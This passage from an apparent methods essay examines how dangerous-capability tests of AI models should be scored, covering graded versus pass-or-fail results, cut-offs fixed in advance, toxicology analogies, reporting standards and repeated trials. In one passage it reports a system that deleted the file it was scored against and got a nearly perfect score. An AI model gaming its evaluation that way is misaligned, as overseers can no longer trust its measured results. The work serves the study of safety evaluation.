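Ho and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It can rank two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, but the units are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero, and GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 on that scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method, instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). A safety threshold of "160 on the index"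 would mean little until somebody worked out what a model at 160 can do.

A single number may also be too little to describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues accept that capability isn't really one-dimensional, and found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, which mostly measure refusals and truthfulness. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, and three factors explained 77%. A general index could hide a model's unusual strength in virology behind its mediocre coding. An index for one narrow field has less of this problem.

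The estimates can also be unstable, because AI testers usually have thousands of questions but only a few dozen or a few hundred models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and used the first half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions on one benchmark. In the second half, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

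### What a cut-off costs in trials

Cutting a graded score in two loses a calculable amount of evidence. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a tester wants to know whether a new model has a slightly higher mean than an old one. If the mean rises by a small amount δ, the success rate rises by δ × φ, where φ is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, because only the trials just below the cut-off turn into successes. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is P(1 − P), where P is the success rate. Relative to the graded score, each trial then provides this much information about the mean:

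φ² / (P(1 − P))

With the cut-off at the median, φ is 0.399 and P is 0.5, so the result is 2/π, or 64%. If only 5% of trials pass, φ is 0.103 and the result is 22%.

| Share of trials that pass | Information kept | Pass-or-fail trials that match 100 graded trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 31% | 58% | 172 |
| 16% | 44% | 228 |
| 5% | 22% | 447 |
| 1% | 7% | 1,394 |

Dangerous tasks are often in the bottom rows, at least when a capability first appears.

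*The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) found the same percentages for correlations. In one of its examples, a sample of 80 people has a 78% chance of detecting a moderate correlation. Splitting one of the variables into two groups at its mean reduces that chance to 57%, the same as using the original measurements with only 50 people. Altman and Royston estimate that splitting a variable at the median reduces statistical power as much as discarding about a third of the data.

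The table is exact only for very small differences. If two models' mean scores differ by half a standard deviation, a tester needs about 63 graded trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A tester who records only passes and fails needs about 99 trials of each model if the weaker one passes half of its trials, and about 214 if it passes 5%.

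Medical trials can lose precision when they report outcomes as yes or no. Erik van Zwet, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell examined 21,435 randomised clinical trials, of which 66% had a yes-or-no outcome. On average, those trials had more participants than the trials with numerical outcomes, but larger standard errors. Some of the outcomes were naturally yes or no, so not all of the loss was avoidable. *Using a dose-finding benchmark to quantify the loss incurred by dichotomization* examines the same problem in studies that compare several doses of a drug.

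Altman and Royston note that the loss of information can be quite small even with only four or five groups. For four equally common levels, the calculation gives 86% of the information, so 116 trials would be as informative as 100 scored on a fine scale. A few well-chosen milestones may therefore be nearly as good as a score out of 100.

All these figures assume that the models' scores differ in mean but not in spread, which may be false for AI models. Suppose two models have the same mean score, but the second has twice the standard deviation. If 5% of the first model's trials pass a cut-off, 21% of the second's will. Comparing means would show no difference, but comparing success rates would show that the second model is four times as likely to reach the dangerous level. A commenter raised a similar case under Erik's post, and Erik agreed that a test of proportions can detect a change in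 spread that a test of means can't.

The saving also disappears if every trial ends at either step 0 or step 20, because the mean step count is then the success rate multiplied by 20.

### Unequal steps and unequal harm

The most common objection to counting steps is that they aren't equal units. One step of an attack might be a routine network scan, and another might require a new way to break the network's encryption, so a model that has gone from 5 steps to 10 has not necessarily doubled in ability.

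Ordinal models answer part of this, because they use only the order of the levels. The best known is the graded response model, which Samejima published in 1969. *Optimized questionnaire item selection for tracking the progression of motor symptoms* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease, builds it from the two-parameter model by giving each level k its own difficulty, b_k:

P(level k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

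All levels of one task share the same a. The probability of ending exactly at level k is the probability of reaching level k or higher, minus the probability of reaching level k + 1 or higher. With only one level above zero, this is the ordinary two-parameter model, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes when applying the graded model to marks from AI judges. Samejima added a version for continuous scores in 1973, according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026). That version would suit results such as the speed of a program.

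Suppose a simulated attack has three levels: a foothold in the network (b = −1), stolen passwords (b = 1) and full control (b = 4), with a = 1. The model predicts these results for an AI model with an ability of 0 and another with an ability of 2:

| Where the trial ends | Ability 0 | Ability 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No foothold | 27% | 5% |
| Foothold | 46% | 22% |
| Stolen passwords | 25% | 61% |
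| Full control | 2% | 12% |

The tester estimates the difficulties from the results, so the levels don't have to be evenly spaced. Here the gap between passwords and full control is 3 units, and the gap before it is 2. Those distances depend on the assumptions that the curve is logistic and that one ability governs all three levels. The second assumption fails if full control requires a skill that the earlier levels don't.

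Even a perfect scale of difficulty would not measure harm. Suppose a foothold costs the victim $1,000, stolen passwords $20,000 and full control $1 million. The expected loss per attempt is then about $23,500 for the weaker model and about $132,000 for the stronger one. If the levels are scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, the mean level rises only from 1.0 to 1.8, while the expected loss rises more than fivefold. Most of the weaker model's expected loss comes from the 2% of attempts that end in full control.

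The dollar figures have to come from a study of the threat, because no analysis of test scores can supply them. So the objection about unequal difficulty has a reasonable answer, but the objection that completing half the steps need not cause half the harm still holds.

### Means and marks

A mean score also doesn't show whether any trial finished. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% overall on OSWorld 2.0. If completed tasks count as 100%, the tasks it failed had an average score of about 43%. A model that completed nothing but scored 54.8% on every task would have the same overall score. The problem is worst on the longest tasks, where completion rates fell towards zero while partial scores stayed high. A report can remove this ambiguity by publishing how many trials ended at each level as well as the mean.

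Comparisons with people can make a mean or an index easier to interpret. Ho and colleagues related their capability scores to METR's time horizons and found a close fit (R² = 0.85), with each additional unit of capability corresponding to a horizon about 40 times as long. This helps readers interpret the unit, but only by translating it into a success-rate measure.

Another difficulty with rubric marks is that somebody has to award them. In *FUSE*, three human experts and an AI judge marked how usable a model's harmful answers were on a 100-point scale. The judge ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.63, but its marks were 18.4 points higher. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models. A developer with a safety threshold of 60 would also need accurate marks, because this judge might give about 63 to an answer that the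 experts gave 45.

A developer also cannot add different graded scores together. Jin and colleagues measure knowledge as an ability, resistance to manipulation in rubric marks, and refusals as a proportion, and they point out that a sum of the three would be meaningless. Human baselines and better marking make each score easier to interpret, but a threshold that covers several capabilities still needs a separate rule for each.

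### When the score is still rising

A tester can't calculate a graded EC50 without knowing the maximal response, but AI tests often stop while the score is still rising because more tokens cost more money.

Suppose an agent commits simulated fraud, with no limit on how much it can steal. It steals an average of $95 with a budget of half a million tokens, $182 with one million and $333 with two million. A Hill curve with n = 1, a maximum of $2,000 and an EC50 of 10 million tokens fits these results almost exactly. But a curve with a maximum of $20,000 and an EC50 of 118 million tokens comes within $14 of every point. Chance variation between trials would probably be larger than that, so these results aren't enough to tell which EC50 is right.

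The problem is smaller if the task fixes the maximum. Nobody can complete more than 20 steps of a 20-step task, so the tester can report the budget at which the mean number of completed steps reaches 10. That budget differs from the model's own EC50 if the model would level off below 20 steps. If the mean never reaches 10, the tester can report that the required budget is above the largest one tried.

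Success rates have an advantage here because their maximum possible value is always 100%, but they can still lack an ED50. GPT-5.5 levelled off at completing about 13% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, so it did not reach a 50% success rate at any budget tested.

The objection to the EC50 still applies to open-ended scores, but a tester can instead report the budget at which the score first reaches a chosen level. On either curve, the simulated fraud first brings in $300 at a budget between one and two million tokens. Like a toxicologist's benchmark dose, this figure doesn't depend on where the curve would eventually level off.

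## The case for reporting both, with the cut-off fixed in advance

A tester who records a graded result for every trial can calculate a success rate from those results and report both. The third position is that testers should choose the cut-off before the first trial, record how far each trial gets, and publish the whole distribution along with the success rate at that cut-off.

The cut-off must be fixed before the developer sees the results, because the success rate can depend heavily on it. A developer that had already seen all of model B's trials end after 13 steps could find a reason to put the cut-off at step 14, and might sincerely believe it.

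### How toxicologists choose a benchmark response

Toxicologists have a similar problem. Regulators want a single dose to base an exposure limit on, but some studies count sick animals and others measure things like body weight. The benchmark dose method works with both kinds of data. The assessor chooses a small change in response, called the benchmark response, then fits a curve to the data and reads off the dose that produces that change.

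For quantal data, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) states the benchmark response as "extra risk", which is the share of otherwise unaffected subjects that the dose would affect:

extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

If 4% of untreated animals develop tumours, an extra risk of 10% means 13.6% of treated animals develop them. EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) makes 10% the standard level for comparing chemicals, because most animal studies can't detect a much smaller effect. The 10% level isn't a default for setting exposure limits, where an assessor might use 5% or less for a severe effect, more than 10% for an early warning sign, and 1% for studies of people. EPA asks assessors to justify their choice each time and to report the result at 10% as well.

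For continuous data, EPA prefers to use a change that experts already regard as biologically significant. If nobody knows what change would be harmful, the assessor can use a shift in the mean equal to one standard deviation among the untreated animals. EPA wants the dose for that shift reported in every case, again for comparison.

An EPA example shows how the two kinds of benchmark differ. Suppose a 10% change in an adult animal's body weight is significant. A curve fitted to the weights gives the dose at which the average animal changes by 10%. The assessor could instead count the animals that changed by at least 10% and find the dose that adds 10% extra risk of such a change. The second dose will usually be lower, because some animals reach a 10% change at much lower doses than the average animal does. To find it, the assessor must also choose both the size of the change and the share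 of animals, which are the magnitude and incidence that Chiu and Slob ask for.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses the same method with different statistics. EPA and EFSA have also disagreed about the right benchmark response for continuous data, so agreeing on a method doesn't determine the cut-off.

### Deciding on the lower bound

Regulators normally base a limit on the lower confidence bound of the benchmark dose, the BMDL, rather than on the best estimate. EPA defines the BMDL as the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. EFSA's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) calls for averaging several fitted curves and taking the lower end of the resulting interval. It also calls for the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end, as a measure of uncertainty.

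The older method was to find the highest tested dose at which a study detected no harm. EPA objects that the result can only be one of the tested doses, and that the method ignores the slope of the curve and the uncertainty in it. The method also tends to give a higher dose when the study is small, because a small study misses effects that a large one would detect. By contrast, a small study usually gives a lower BMDL, because its interval is wider.

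Reporting that the model failed all ten trials has the same weakness as the older method. A developer can avoid this weakness by basing the decision on whichever end of the interval is worse for safety. Suppose a fitted curve puts a 10% success rate at 8 million tokens, with a lower bound of 3 million, and the developer wants to let users use 5 million. That would be acceptable if the decision were based on the best estimate, but not if it were based on the lower bound. For a success rate at a fixed token budget, the cautious end is the upper bound.

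### Crump's hybrid method

A hybrid method keeps the measurements but states the benchmark in quantal terms. Toxicologists usually credit it to the statistician Kenneth Crump, who published it in 1995. The assessor picks a cut-off that few untreated animals exceed, fits a curve to the measurements, and uses the fitted mean and spread to calculate what proportion of animals would exceed the cut-off at each dose.

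Suppose the measurements follow a bell curve with the same spread at every dose, and 1% of the controls exceed the cut-off.

- The cut-off is then 2.33 standard deviations above the controls' mean.
- An extra risk of 10% means that 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 10.9% of the treated animals exceed it.
- For 10.9% of a bell curve to lie above the cut-off, its mean has to be 1.23 standard deviations below the cut-off.
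- The mean has therefore moved by 2.33 − 1.23 = 1.10 standard deviations.

EPA's benchmark of one standard deviation has the same basis, with a cut-off that 1.4% of the controls exceed. The required shift depends a good deal on how rare the outcome is among the controls:

| Controls beyond the cut-off | Treated animals beyond it at 10% extra risk | Shift in the mean (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
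| 5% | 14.5% | 0.6 |
| 1.4% | 11.3% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 10.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.8 |

An AI tester could use an older model that the developer considers acceptable as the control group. Suppose the older model completes 8 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and so reaches a cut-off of 15 steps in about 1% of trials. A new model with the same spread would reach the cut-off in 10.9% of trials if its mean were about 11.3 steps. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the tester would need about 14 trials of each model if comparing mean steps, and about 90 of each if counting successes.

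This saving depends on the results following a bell curve, and AI results often don't. Model A's ten trials have a mean of 13 steps and a standard deviation of 5. A bell curve with those values would put about one trial in ten at step 20, but three of the ten reached it. The hybrid method would have underestimated the rate of the dangerous outcome by a factor of three, an error visible only in the individual results.

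### What STREAM asks of model reports

AI developers usually publish a report on each new model, including its results on dangerous-capability tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the parts of these reports that cover chemical and biological benchmarks. Several of its 28 criteria concern cut-offs.

For full credit, a developer has to state what range of scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and disclose whether it set that range before or after running the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at fixing laboratory problems. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier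 than helping in a real laboratory.

Another criterion requires the developer to describe what results would have changed its overall conclusion about risk. For full credit, the developer must also disclose whether it registered this interpretation publicly or with a credible outside body. The example is a rule that raises a model's risk level if the model meets at least three of five conditions, such as beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.

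STREAM is less demanding about distributions. It asks for the most relevant summary figures, which McCaslin and colleagues expect will usually be the mean and the maximum, and encourages, but does not require, a plot of all the runs. They include the maximum because a single dangerous answer can matter even if the average answer is harmless. But the maximum tends to rise with the number of runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is about 2.5. Two developers who test the same model with different numbers of runs could therefore report quite different maximums, but their full distributions would still be comparable.

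Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the standard with three earlier reports, from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that none of the developers stated concretely in its report what results would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" but kept them internal. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark without explaining how the benchmarks would combine into a higher risk level.

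In one case, the scoring format mattered as much as any cut-off. OpenAI ran a virology test in a multiple-choice format with one right answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick every correct option. When SecureBio tested the two models that way, on a slightly different set of questions, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models would be above a 50% cut-off in the first format and below it in the second, so testers have to fix the format along with the cut-off.

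### Two cut-offs from AI practice

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through how a tester might set a cut-off for cyberattacks. It starts with the decision the test will inform, which in this example is whether to allow the release of an AI system. The imagined attacker is a software developer at a power plant or similar facility who has no training in hacking but wants to attack the employer. This insider already knows the site and can write code, so there is no need to test whether the system can help with either. The insider lacks the ability to move from one computer to another on the network without detection. The cut-off is a 10% success rate at writing code that does this and causes damage, such as wiping a server.

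This threshold has both a magnitude and an incidence, and it determines how many trials the test needs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, a tester needs 29 trials with no successes or 46 with one success.

Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while designing the test, because arguments about it are much more damaging once the results are in. They also recommend scoring intermediate checkpoints, so they support both halves of the third position. They don't offer a general rule for the percentage. In their view, whether success on 5% of tasks is dangerous depends on the threat.

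In a second example, on safeguards, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave real help with harmful requests. An AI judge gave each response separate scores from 0 to 1 for compliance, relevance to the request, and the share of a list of harmful details that the response contained. A response counted as a success only if it reached 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the third. The third cut-off is lower because the lists are deliberately broad, and a response can be harmful without covering everything on them.

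Timm and colleagues then compared this rule with human judgements of 600 responses, and the two agreed on 89% of them. The rule wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that people considered harmless, but missed 23.6% of those that people considered successes. If those error rates held elsewhere, a true success rate of 50% would appear as about 39%. Testers who keep the three scores can see how many failures were narrow, such as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.45, and how much a slightly lower cut-off would raise the success rate.

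### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that commits the company to extra safeguards when a model becomes dangerous enough. In the versions in force in 2025, the main thresholds were described in words, without a fixed success rate or score. McCaslin and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic and OpenAI both treated substantial help to a malicious novice with biological or chemical weapons as a reason for concern. Somebody has to decide how much help is substantial before anyone can use a test result to judge whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

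Numbers appeared a level below the formal thresholds, in the tests that companies used as evidence. These included Anthropic's benchmark thresholds, OpenAI's internal thresholds and the test scores that Google DeepMind planned to use. For cybersecurity, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic's policy called for continuing assessment of risk but set no formal threshold, even in words, at any safety level. The company still ran extensive tests, including 23 private hacking challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines.

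A threshold described in words doesn't become obsolete when models saturate a benchmark, and it lets a company weigh several kinds of evidence together. But the company can also decide what the words mean after it has seen the results. Reed and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the company publishes an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, and can revise that set openly.

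### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The thresholds in these frameworks limit what a model can do, but people ultimately care about harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary, from risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. OpenAI's framework at the time called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

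Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They regard risk thresholds as better in principle, but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to guide decisions directly. A company that had to stay under a risk limit would also have a reason to produce low estimates.

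The severity in a risk threshold determines the cut-off in a quantal report, and the likelihood determines the acceptable success rate. In the 20-step attack, suppose a developer will accept at most one additional theft of customers' passwords a year. If the attack exposes the passwords at step 10, the cut-off is step 10. If the developer expects 200 real attempts a year, it can accept success in at most 0.5% of them. If real attempts succeed half as often as trials, the capability threshold is "reaches step 10 in 1% of trials". If there were actually 2,000 attempts a year, the success rate in that threshold would have to be 0.1%.

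Other industries often set several limits instead of one. They plot how frequently accidents kill at least N people, and the permitted frequency falls as N rises. A developer could set similar limits on the share of trials that reach at least step k, such as 1% for step 10 and 0.1% for step 20. Model B reached step 10 in all ten trials, so it would break the first limit, and model A would break both. A reader needs the whole distribution to check results against several limits.

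### Who chooses, and what to publish

Fixing the cut-off in advance prevents the results from influencing it, but doesn't make it correct. The cut-off is still a judgement about harm. Even after decades of experience with benchmark doses, EPA leaves the choice of benchmark response to be justified case by case.

Fixing the cut-off in advance could even do harm if a developer kept to it after testing had shown it to be wrong. AI systems sometimes find routes that nobody planned for. Gekker and colleagues describe a system whose score depended on matching the contents of a file. It deleted the file, submitted nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. An attacking model might similarly reach the passwords without going through the first nine steps. STREAM allows a developer to change its registered interpretation, provided the report acknowledges the change. With the full results available, readers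 can also apply the old cut-off and compare.

Another worry is that reporting two numbers lets a developer emphasise whichever makes its model look safer. It could advertise a success rate of zero for a model that always fails at step 18 or 19, or an average seven steps short of the end for model A. The remedy is to decide before testing which measure will determine whether a model is cleared. Otherwise, if each measure has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model and passing either is enough, the chance of wrongly clearing it can be almost 10%. Reporting only one number doesn't prevent selective reporting, since the developer can still choose the cut-off, the scoring format and the token budget without telling anyone.

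The hardest objection to answer is that if most trials of a biological task fail at the same stage, a malicious reader can learn from the published distribution where the model needs help. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, sorts information about biological tests into three tiers. Overall findings such as a model's accuracy are normally public, detailed analysis of results goes only to trusted experts and agencies, and specific weaknesses of a model stay private, although the right tier can depend on the result.

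Developers can often publish how many trials ended at each level without revealing much, as long as the report doesn't describe the levels. When even these counts are sensitive, the developer could follow STREAM's approach to confidential details and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which confirms in the public report that it has seen them. That body could also receive the cut-off before the first trial and check that the developer didn't change it.

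Some experts consulted by the Forum want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the results should contain fewer hazardous details. That reasoning holds for a model whose trials all end by step 5. But if the developer reported only the success rate, a model that fails every trial at step 18 or 19 would support the same claim. Outsiders most need to see the distribution of steps that this second model reached, which is also what the developer has most reason to withhold.

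## What a 50% success rate says about single tasks

Suppose a model gets one trial at each of 100 hacking tasks and succeeds at 50 of them. It may solve those 50 every time and the others never. Or it may have an even chance at every task, in which case another round of trials would produce a different list of successes. The success rate is 50% either way, but in the first case half of the targets are safe from this model, and in the second none are.

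Running each task a second time distinguishes the two cases. If the outcomes are fixed, the model solves the same 50 tasks again, so it succeeds both times on 50% of the tasks. If they depend on chance, it succeeds both times on about 25%. AI researchers call this share pass^2. More generally, pass^k is the probability that all k trials on a task succeed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) credits this measure to Yao and colleagues (2024).

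If p is the model's probability of success at a particular task, and the trials are independent, pass^2 is the average of p² over the tasks. That average has two parts:

pass^2 = (mean of p)² + variance of p

The first part is the square of the ordinary success rate. The second measures how much the tasks differ, which you can't learn from a single trial per task.

| The model's chance of success | Success rate | pass^2 |
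| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% at half of the tasks, 0% at the rest | 50% | 50% |
| 90% at half of the tasks, 10% at the rest | 50% | 41% |
| 100% at 32% of the tasks, 0% at another 32%, 50% at the rest | 50% | 41% |
| 50% at every task | 50% | 25% |

The two middle rows have the same pass^2, although the model is certain to solve a third of the tasks in one row and isn't certain to solve any in the other. Their pass^4 values are also close, at 33% and 34%. So pass^2 is good evidence of how much success rates vary across tasks, but poor evidence of how those rates are distributed.

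A tester with more than two trials per task can estimate the chance that two trials both succeed by counting pairs. If a model succeeds in 6 of 8 trials, both trials succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, or 54%. Squaring the observed 75% success rate would give 56%, but this method overestimates on average because chance variation in the observed rate inflates its square.

### Tolerance or chance in toxicology

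Toxicologists have argued over the same ambiguity for decades. In Trevan and Bliss's account, each animal has its own tolerance, so a dose that kills half of the mice kills the half with the lowest tolerances. But the dose-response curve would look the same if all the mice were alike and each had a 50% chance of dying at that dose. In *The individual tolerance concept is not the sole explanation for the probit*, Newman and McCloskey (2000) point out that the evidence for tolerances came from experiments such as slowly infusing cats with digitalis until their hearts stopped. Because the cats died, they could not be dosed again to find out whether each one's lethal dose was a lasting trait.

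They illustrate the difference with a population that lives below a source of poison. Each release is strong enough to kill half of the original population, and the survivors have time to recover before the next one. If each animal has a fixed tolerance, the first release kills half of the population and later ones kill almost none of the survivors. If death is a matter of chance, each release kills half of the remaining animals, leaving 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%. The share that survives two releases corresponds to pass^2, with survival in place of success.

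Newman and McCloskey tested both explanations by putting 40 zebrafish into an anaesthetic five times, a week apart, and timing how long each fish took to lose consciousness. Individual fish tended to be consistently quick or slow. After adjustment for body weight and for differences between the five trials, about 72% of the remaining variation was between fish, which supports the fixed-tolerance explanation.

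An experiment with mosquitofish had the opposite result. Of 360 fish in a lethal salt solution, 56% died, while all 160 fish in a weaker solution survived. At least four weeks later, Newman and McCloskey put survivors of both groups into lethal salt water. The survivors of the stronger solution should have lasted longer, because the least tolerant fish in their group had died, but there was no significant difference. An experiment with the pesticide pentachlorophenol had the same outcome. In the salt experiment, fish went on dying for weeks after the first exposure, so lasting damage might have cancelled out the survivors' higher tolerance. This explanation is less convincing for pentachlorophenol, because the deaths stopped within eight hours.

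*General Unified Threshold Model of Survival* (Jager, Albert and colleagues, 2011) combines the two explanations in one framework, known as GUTS. In one special case, each animal has its own threshold and dies when the damage exceeds it. In the other, all animals share a threshold, and damage above it raises an animal's probability of dying.

It can be hard to tell whether fixed tolerances or chance better explains which individuals die, as a recent test on beetles shows. *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide* (Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski, 2024) describes beetles given the same dose three times, about a month apart. Beetles from unsprayed meadows died mostly after the first dose, as fixed tolerances predict. Beetles from sprayed fields died at a similar rate after the first and second doses, as chance predicts, though earlier spraying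 might already have removed the susceptible ones. *Correspondence on “Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles”* (Ashauer, 2024) reports a data-entry error that had tripled the second and third doses in the original GUTS analysis. With the error corrected, the chance model fitted both groups better, but not by enough to rule out fixed tolerances. Ashauer, who helped to develop GUTS, adds that neither model has fitted consistently better across more than 100 data sets.

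In an AI test with many tasks, the tasks correspond to the animals and the trials to the exposures. The AI tester has a big advantage because they can reset the task and use a fresh copy of the model for every trial, whereas an exposure can kill an animal or leave damage that affects its response to the next exposure.

### Response rates in drug trials

Doctors face this ambiguity when they read a response rate. Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, imagines a trial in which 1,000 patients each take a drug once and 700 respond. The result is equally compatible with a drug that works for 70% of patients and one that works for every patient 70% of the time. Many readers would conclude the first. If the second is true, there are no "non-responders", and a search for the gene that makes them different would be futile.

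Applying a cut-off to a graded measurement can make some patients look like non-responders even when everyone benefits equally. In Senn's example, a trial compares two asthma drugs and counts a patient as a responder if one drug improves a measure of lung function by at least 200 ml more than the other. Suppose the true advantage is 250 ml for every patient. If repeated measurements of the same patient vary with a standard deviation of 100 ml, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of about 141 ml. The cut-off is then 0.35 standard deviations below the average difference, so 36% of patients miss it by chance and the response rate is 64%.

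Senn's remedy is to repeat the comparison on the same patients. Suppose 24 of 32 patients reach the cut-off the first time and 24 the second time. If response is a fixed trait, the same 24 patients respond twice and the same 8 fail twice. If response is independent from one occasion to the next, about 18 respond twice, 12 respond once and 2 fail both times. Both cases give a 75% response rate on each occasion, so only the pattern within patients can distinguish the two cases.

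Some indirect evidence suggests that large differences in how patients respond to a drug are less common than doctors assume. If a drug helped some patients greatly and others not at all, outcomes would usually be more spread out in the treated group than in the control group. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* reports that in most trials the spread hardly changed or even fell. But equal spreads don't prove that every patient benefits equally, because a drug might give the most help to patients who would otherwise have done worst.

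### How often METR's repeated trials agree

METR's data contain the repetitions that most drug trials lack. In those data, 83% of trial sets were unanimous (all passes or all fails). Nguyen and Fithian calculated an expected share of about 60% by assuming that the trials were independent and using each model's fitted curve, which gives every task of the same length the same probability of success.

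The 60% is high because many of METR's tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. If a model has a 99% chance of success on a task, eight trials will be unanimous 92% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time if its chance is 50%. So 83% unanimity doesn't mean that 83% of tasks have a fixed outcome.

The gap between 60% and 83% is evidence that trials of the same task have the same outcome more often than task length can explain. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and a particular model may be unusually good at one task but not another. Nguyen and Fithian allow for both in their second statistical model. A technical fault shared by the trials would also give them the same outcome.

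Another way to measure the agreement is to ask how much the 50% horizon shrinks if a model has to succeed four times in a row. Zhao reports an analysis of the same data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that the horizon becomes about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter on average, depending on the release of METR's data. If every task had a fixed outcome, the horizon would not shrink. If all tasks of the same length had the same probability of success, a model would have a 50% chance of four successes in a row only on tasks where it succeeds in 84% of single trials. On a METR curve with a slope of b = 0.8, those tasks are eight times shorter than the original 50% horizon. The observed figure is between these two, and considerably closer to the one for fixed outcomes.

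### Ord's half-life

Repeated trials also matter for explaining why models fail at long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has a constant risk of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Survival analysts call such a risk, for an attempt that has not yet failed, the hazard. A constant hazard makes the success rate decay like a radioactive isotope:

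P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life, which is also the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This would explain why a model that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. Ord suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any one of them ruins the attempt, and that models were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

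Under the proposal, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 minutes and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this close enough, given the noise in the data.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as the task goes on:

P(t) = exp(−(t/s)^c)

The scale s depends on how capable the model is. If the shape c is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard falls with time if c is below 1 and rises if c is above 1. Hamilton estimated c to be below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepted the result and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis.

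The choice of curve has little effect near the 50% horizon but a large one elsewhere. The following figures are for a model with a 50% horizon of four hours:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success rate at 16-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, c = 0.6 | 36 minutes | 12 seconds | 20% |
| METR's logistic, b = 0.8 | 42 minutes | 46 seconds | 25% |

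We can't tell from the data which of the last two is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve fitted better for another seven.

### Why the curve can't show how risk changes within a task

Ord's revised conclusion is that a model becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a single task, but the curve pools many different tasks. Suppose METR's collection had two equally common kinds of task, and a model had a constant hazard on each, with a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard kind and 8 hours on the easy kind. Its pooled success rate would be 58% at one-hour tasks, 45% at two hours, 36% at four and 25% at eight. If all the tasks had the same constant hazard, a 58% success rate at one hour would fall to 34% at two hours, 12% at four and 1% at eight. The pooled curve is flatter because almost all of the successes at long tasks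 come from the easy kind. Anyone who treated all the tasks as alike would wrongly conclude that the hazard falls as the model works through a task.

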